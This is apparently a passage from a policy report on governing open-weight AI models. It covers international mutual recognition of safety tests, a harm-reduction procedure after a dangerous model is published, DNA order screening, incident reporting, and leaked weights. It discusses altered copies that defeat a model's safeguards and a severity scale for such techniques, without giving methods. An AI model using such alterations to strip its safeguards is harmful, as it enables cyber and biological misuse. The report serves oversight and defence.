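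Beijing has given mixed signals about whether it will restrict open-weight models. In a July speech to an AI conference, Xi urged attendees to encourage open source but also warned about the pace of AI's advance, as reported in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have predicted a crackdown since January 2025, while open releases have continued. Drafters in other countries should not assume either that China will restrict the next dangerous model or that it will refuse to.

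### Recognising another country's tests

If three countries held 30-day reviews one after another, a developer would wait 90 days. Parallel reviews would take 30 days but would give three governments copies of the unpublished weights. Mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's test results, would avoid both problems.

Countries could accept each other's test results but make their own decisions. Two authorities might agree that a model completes a certain attack in 12% of attempts, while one sets its limit at 10% and the other at 15%. They would need to use the same tasks and the same budget for altering the model, and to share their logs, which can reveal a faulty set-up like the one in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3. Each authority should also be free to repeat a test when a result is close to its threshold.

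An arrangement between the United States and China would be harder, since neither is likely to give the other unpublished weights. In a modest version that doesn't require this, each government would test its own developers' models on agreed tasks, then send the other the scores and a few days' notice of the release. Once the weights were public, the other government could run the same tests to check whether the reported scores were accurate. That would be too late to stop the release, but a government caught misreporting would have less credibility at the next one.

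The two governments share some interests. China's commerce ministry says that AI able to write and modify malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state groups acquired it. But both countries may want such tools for their own agencies, so agreement is more likely on biological weapons than on cyberattacks. A national law should let its testing authority accept foreign test results if an agreement comes into force, and should work without one until then.

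### When a published model turns out to be dangerous

Tests will miss some dangers, and people will find new ways to alter models that have already passed. The law therefore needs a procedure for reducing harm once the weights can no longer be recalled. The table gives an example, with deadlines that a drafter could adjust.

| Who acts | Within three days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Warns operators of exposed systems and sends platforms a list of the affected files | Tests the model again, along with its most popular altered copies |
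| Developer | Restricts its hosted service and hands over what it knows | Offers a safer version and helps with repairs |
| Hosting platforms | Remove the listed files | Search for altered copies |
| Cloud services | Monitor or stop their own hosted versions | Report suspected misuse |
| DNA suppliers, for a biological danger | Tighten checks on new orders | Review recent orders |

The authority needs a way to decide which findings justify this effort. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a severity scale for techniques that defeat a model's safeguards. The scale is based on how much ability a technique adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. An authority could adapt the scale to open weights. An altered copy that anyone can download would score close to the maximum for ease of use and ease of finding from the first day.

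A warning can help attackers as well as defenders, so the authority should first tell the people who can repair the systems at risk, give them a short time to act, and then publish the details. The United States already has a channel for this in the clearinghouse created by Executive Order 14409, through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities.

Warnings reduce harm only if operators act on them. If operators repair 5% of the remaining vulnerable systems each day, 49% are still exposed after two weeks; at 10% a day, 23% are. An authority could help smaller operators by paying for technicians and by running the dangerous model against widely used software, so that maintainers learn of flaws before attackers exploit them. At UK AISI's estimate of $46 a run, ten runs on each of 1,000 important projects would cost $460,000, though checking the results and writing the repairs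 would cost far more.

In biology, the best remaining place to enforce controls may be the purchase of materials. Someone building a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA, and a supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This check works whichever model the customer used. If each supplier independently catches 90% of dangerous orders, someone who tries three suppliers has a 27% chance of getting an order through. Requiring the first supplier that refuses an order to alert the others would make trying several suppliers much less effective. Screening does little against a group that can make its own DNA or buy it in a country without checks.

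The authority can learn from incident reports whether the danger is real outside a laboratory. Developers, platforms, cloud services and victims should report suspected misuse within days and include the model's name and, if they have it, the file's hash. Investigators often won't be able to tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all, so a low number of reports wouldn't prove that a model was safe. The reports would still help the authority choose which abilities to test for in the next release.

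### Leaks and thefts

Weights can also become public against the developer's will. If someone steals a closed model and posts it online, the danger to the public is the same as after a deliberate release, and the same emergency measures should apply. But the developer has not evaded the duty to have the model tested before release, so any penalty should depend on whether it protected the weights adequately and how quickly it reported the theft. A developer that fears the full penalty for an illegal release might conceal a theft that the authority needs to know about within hours.

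A developer could claim that a deliberate release was a leak. To make that harder, the law could require developers of covered models to log every access to the weights and store the logs where the developers can't alter them. If the logs were missing, the developer would have to prove that it did not publish the model.

A leaked model may never have gone through a tampering evaluation, because its developer expected to offer it only through monitored services. The authority should therefore test an altered copy immediately. It can do this without the developer's help, although the developer's test records would save time.

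The law should also state that stolen weights do not count as published. Otherwise, someone who redistributed them could claim the exemption that export rules give to public material, and the developer of another model could argue that its release adds no risk because the stolen one is already available. That argument may be correct, and the authority has to consider it when deciding what a refusal would achieve. But if a theft automatically relaxed the threshold for every later model, its harm would extend to releases the authority could still have stopped.
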